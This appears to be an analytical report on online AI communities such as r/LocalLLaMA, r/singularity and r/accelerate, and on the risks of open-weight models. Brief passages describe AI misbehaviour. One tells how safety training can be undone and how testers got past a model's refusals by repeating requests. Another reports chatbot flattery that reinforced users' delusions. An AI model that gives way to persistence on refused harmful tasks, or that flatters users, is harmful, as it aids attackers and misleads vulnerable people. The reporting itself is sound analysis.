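Nobody can recall weights after publication. Some members found that reassuring, but it is also the main argument against releasing the most capable models. AISI acknowledges the benefits of open weights, including for safety research, but points out that the operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model, while a developer can do none of this with copies on other people's machines.

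Users can also undo a model's safety training, because further training can teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. The uncensored models on r/LocalLLaMA are proof of this, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it is a good thing. AISI's testers didn't have to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro to measure its hacking skills. When it occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

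There will always be bad actors, but the risk from a model depends on how much more they can do with it than without it. It may well add little to scam emails, but it seems to help more with hacking. The fix for a security flaw often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This used to take a skilled specialist. Members in the sample were writing almost two years earlier, when the models they could download were much weaker.

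Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos would keep dangerous capabilities closed. That seems sensible for a model that can break into hospitals, but someone would have to recognize the danger before release, and developers in every country would have to agree to withhold such models.

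### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Companies may have had private models at the same level earlier.

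Those figures are for general ability. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, on purpose or not, so the three-month figure for Kimi may understate how far behind it is.

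This is mostly good news for r/LocalLLaMA. One member in the sample was still waiting for a local model that could compete with OpenAI's $200 plan, and thought that none could, "not even DeepSeek". People willing to wait a few months can now have most of what others pay for, though they may not be able to run it at home. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics card scored 23 points below the overall leader on a common index, while the best for a single server scored 10 points below. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

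People who worry about release see the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before everyone can download a model that finds them. AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models in April 2026. A gap of six or seven months would give defenders only until October or November, though AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

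The three months between Kimi and Ergo also limit what American law can achieve by itself. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, the best model available for download would still be Kimi. The US government has been undecided about how to treat open models. On 5 August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated banning open models that summer and decided against it.

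## r/singularity, r/accelerate and where discussion moved

People on r/LocalLLaMA argue mostly about who should control AI. r/singularity is about what happens once AI becomes superintelligent, meaning much more capable than people at nearly everything. The forum describes itself as a community that expects this in the near future and thinks "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity". Both people who are eager for the singularity and people who dread it can agree with that.

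### Hope and fear on r/singularity

Among 22 posts from one day in late April 2024, hope was more common than fear. One user expected AGI to sort a huge photo collection and perhaps rebuild the scenes so the user could relive them. Another shared a YouTuber's forecast of AGI by the end of that year, which didn't come true. The fears were mainly about what people would do with AI. One user wanted conversations with AI to be as confidential as those with a doctor, but expected technology companies to own everyone's data eventually anyway. None of the titles mentioned extinction, though a single day is a very small sample.

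The best measurement, by Qi and colleagues, is older still and uses comments from the first six months after ChatGPT's release. They collected 6,797 comments from r/singularity, more than from any other forum, but only 2,674 people wrote them, at a time when the subreddit had over 955,000 members. They used GPT-3.5 to sort the comments by sentiment. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, while negative comments were more common than positive ones on r/Futurology and r/technology.

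Two researchers also labeled 200 comments by hand to check the software. Its F1 score was 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. Very roughly, three labels in ten were wrong, so a narrow lead for either side could easily be an error. Even a comment correctly labeled negative may not express fear. One that the study quotes calls AI "just another marketing buzzword" because GPT-4 doesn't understand what it writes. The commenter was complaining about hype and probably wasn't worried about superintelligence.

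r/singularity may have been more emotional than cheerful. The study compared seven technology forums with three others by counting emotional words, and r/singularity supplied 44% of the comments on the technology side. Those comments contained more words for positive emotions and more for negative ones, which the researchers read as polarization. Only the negative difference met the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. The comparison group was also odd, as it included r/Futurology, where people talk about technology all the time.

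Newer evidence about r/singularity is mostly impressions. LessWrong user Convolutions wrote, probably in early 2025, that the forum had become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that more people there took AI risk seriously. Convolutions welcomed the change. But the comment appeared under a post complaining that one AI safety campaigner seemed to be everywhere online, so a few very active posters may explain part of the change.

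### The case for going faster

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and oppose slowing it for safety. Many gathered on Twitter from 2022 under the label "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. They call an opponent a "decel", which Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel* explains as a derogatory term for a "decelerationist". The essay adds that most decels wouldn't think of themselves that way. Its example of what decels put at risk is the mRNA vaccine, which saved millions of lives during the Covid pandemic and may lead to treatments for pancreatic cancer.

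Some accelerationists think the danger from superintelligence is imaginary. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument into its premises. Andreessen holds that a scientific claim must be testable and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary proof. He considers predictions that AI will destroy humanity both extraordinary and untestable. He also finds them contradictory, because they describe a system clever enough to destroy the world but dumb enough to follow a rule blindly or be thrown off by a bug. He concludes that they are speculation rather than science.

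The charge of contradiction is the weakest part, because a system can be very good at achieving a goal its developers didn't intend. Testability is a better objection. Nobody can test the extinction claim directly, although researchers can test some of the claims it depends on, such as whether models mislead the people who test them. However, accelerationists themselves rely on promises that superintelligence will end disease, which are just as hard to test in advance.

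Others accept that the danger is real and want to go ahead anyway. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, or "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In this view, AI advances because computer chips improve steadily over decades and because investors have recently put in enormous sums. The investment depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors off and restarting would be difficult. Only the slow improvement in chips would remain.

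Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI experts, had published a kind of reply three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. She also thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry that it would to someone on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

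Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether a pause would end. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a pause for safety research would cut this to 5%. Suppose also that never building it is as bad as extinction. If q is the probability that the pause becomes permanent, the chance of a disaster of either kind is

q + (1 − q) × 0.05

This is above 10% whenever q is more than about 5%, so even a small chance of a permanent pause would justify going ahead. But treating the two disasters as equally bad is generous to wolajacy. People without superintelligence would still have children, and those children could decide to build it. If extinction is ten times as bad as never building superintelligence, the pause is at least as good a bet for any q.

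An accelerationist could object that the calculation leaves out everyone who dies during a temporary pause. About 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. That loss is serious and grows with the length of the pause. But wolajacy's point about investors supports a long delay better than a permanent one, because chips would keep getting cheaper and a restart would eventually cost much less.

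Both essays appeared on LessWrong, where Grace's scored 398 and wolajacy's scored 10. Grace's had been up twenty days longer, but arguments for faster AI development clearly face a difficult audience there.

### r/accelerate

Some accelerationists came to feel the same about r/singularity. According to Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more skeptical forums, including r/singularity.

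Notifier, a service that alerts companies when Reddit users mention their products, has a list called *Subreddits Similar To* that describes forums without naming them. One forum on the list, with 30,911 members, is probably r/accelerate. Its description opens with "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and calls the forum an "AI Maximalist Epistemic Community". If it is r/accelerate, Grace would not be allowed to make her argument there for long. Another forum, with 125 members, bans "neutrals" as well. Its description includes a complaint about the people who had filled up r/singularity and three other forums.

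Accelerationists and at least one safety-minded reader both thought r/singularity had become more cautious. Their agreement is some evidence that it had, because they disagree about whether the change was good. But they may have noticed different things, since an accelerationist may see both a post about losing a job to AI and a post about extinction as equally "anti-AI".

The breakaway was small. By Notifier's figures, r/singularity has about 123 times as many members as the forum that is probably r/accelerate. People can join one without leaving the other, and many may read both.

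In 2025, 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported that r/accelerate's moderators had also quietly banned over 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. A moderator blamed the chatbots, calling language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). Latin Times reports that some of these users claimed to have unlocked "spiritual truths" in conversations with chatbots.

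OpenAI had recently admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" when updating GPT-4o, which could make this problem worse. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model that learns from their immediate reactions can learn to flatter them. If someone tells such a model about a revolutionary theory, its encouragement can lead them to develop an even more ambitious one.

The moderators are not doctors, and their count of people they banned doesn't measure how many had a diagnosis. It also can't show whether chatbots caused the delusions or just gave people who already had them something to talk about. Still, moderators of a pro-AI forum had no obvious reason to exaggerate harm from chatbots, so their report deserves more weight than the same complaint from an opponent of AI.

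### Did people leave Reddit?

In June 2023, thousands of subreddits closed temporarily to protest Reddit's new charges for data access. Outside developers had used this access for free to build apps, and many moderators relied on their tools. Reddit wanted AI companies to pay for the posts they used as training data, but the charges also made several popular apps too expensive to run.

Some protesters moved to Lemmy, free software for running forums much like Reddit's. Volunteers operate the servers, which exchange posts with each other, so no single company can impose a charge. r/Futurology got its own server, and someone set up a copy of r/LocalLLaMA. In May 2025 the copy had about 2,800 readers, while r/LocalLLaMA had hundreds of thousands of members. That number is surprisingly small, given that r/LocalLLaMA's members like to run things themselves.

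r/MachineLearning grew more slowly after 2023, which could look like a sign that researchers were leaving. But r/singularity has slowed down too, and The Hive Index puts its latest yearly gain at roughly 240,000 members, about 6% of its total. The rush of new people after ChatGPT was probably ending everywhere. Member counts are also bad at detecting departures, because someone who loses interest in a subreddit usually just stops reading and never bothers to leave it.

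Discord, a group chat service, is even harder to measure because search engines can't index most of what people write there and outsiders often need an invitation. The directory DiscordHunt lists a Singularity community with 3,226 members, but that community has no stated connection to r/singularity. The entry also dates from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show where anyone went later.

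There is much better data on academics who left X (formerly Twitter) for Bluesky, a similar service. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) matched 276,431 academics on X against all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account. The share was 31.3% in the arts and humanities and 15.7% in engineering and computer science, with no separate figure for machine learning. AI was one of the three posting topics most strongly associated with moving, which may reflect these academics' politics more than their research.

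Most academics who joined Bluesky also kept their X accounts. By early 2025, 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined. Those who kept both were less likely to have become inactive on X than people who had never joined Bluesky. The researchers think many academics opened a second account as a backup in case X got worse.

The study also shows how easily a small circle of like-minded friends can give someone the impression that "everyone is leaving" a platform. After a court suspended X in Brazil in August 2024, about 7% of the Brazilian academics joined Bluesky within 30 days, which let the researchers check whether the academics' contacts in other countries followed. For other moves, they compared similar users and found that a person's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move, then fell back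 to nearly normal within a week. A simple comparison would have exaggerated this influence about tenfold, because people who know each other tend to be similar and react to the same news.

None of this is about Reddit, and there seems to be no comparable study of people leaving r/MachineLearning or r/singularity.

### Forums for single products

Much discussion of AI now takes place in subreddits devoted to one product. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 AI subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025, excluding those that users or moderators had removed. Together, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI accounted for 455,045 of these posts, or about 380 a day. r/singularity and r/MachineLearning each got fewer than 90 a day over much of the same period, even counting removed posts.

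Posts about OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models were each concentrated in one subreddit. Among posts that named a single model, 85.8% of those about OpenAI's models came from r/ChatGPT, 86.1% of those about Anthropic's from r/ClaudeAI, and 96.2% of those about Meta's from r/LocalLLaMA. r/LocalLLaMA also accounted for 24.2% of those about DeepSeek's models.

These percentages can't show that people moved from the general forums, because the researchers chose the 20 subreddits by searching for company and product names, which left out r/singularity and r/MachineLearning. Most people on r/ChatGPT had probably never posted on a research forum, and came because they had started using ChatGPT.

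The study does show how people talk in forums like these. Across the whole period, 38% of posts were negative about the model they mentioned and 20% were positive. Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their software against 150 posts labeled by three people, and it got an F1 score of 0.82. That is better than the 0.7 in the 2023 study, but the newer software classified opinions of a particular model, an easier task than classifying attitudes to AI in general.

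The complaints were mostly practical. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and took GPT-4o away, the share of negative posts about its models rose by 10.3 percentage points. Some users said their writing or coding no longer worked as before, and others felt they had lost a companion. After DeepSeek released R1, posts about its models rose from 119 to 2,253 per 25 days, and the negative share rose by 16 points. Many of those posts came from people who wanted to use R1 but couldn't get through to the overloaded service, so a high negative share can be a sign of popularity.

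Posts about Anthropic's models were negative more often in forums devoted to Anthropic and Claude (36.7%) than elsewhere (28.7%). Regular users run into more limits and faults, and a product's own forum is the obvious place to complain about them.

### AI-generated posts

Some posts in these forums are AI-generated, and in 2026 r/LocalLLaMA's moderators adopted rules against them. Even fans of language models object to such posts, because people go to r/LocalLLaMA largely to find out how a model performs on somebody's real work, and a generated review is useless for that if nobody ran the model.

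Other moderators have a related problem with software. Velasco (2026) reports in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* that another Reddit forum, for open-source software, banned projects coded with AI in October 2026. A program that once took months of evenings to write can now take an afternoon, and the person who posts it may not understand it well enough to fix it.

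Such rules are hard to enforce fairly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they couldn't reliably identify AI-written posts in their data. Moderators have slightly more evidence, because they can check an account's history or question the poster. Even so, they may remove posts by people who did the work themselves and only used a model to translate their write-up into English. They will also miss generated posts that read well, so counts of Reddit users' opinions about AI include an unknown number that no user holds.
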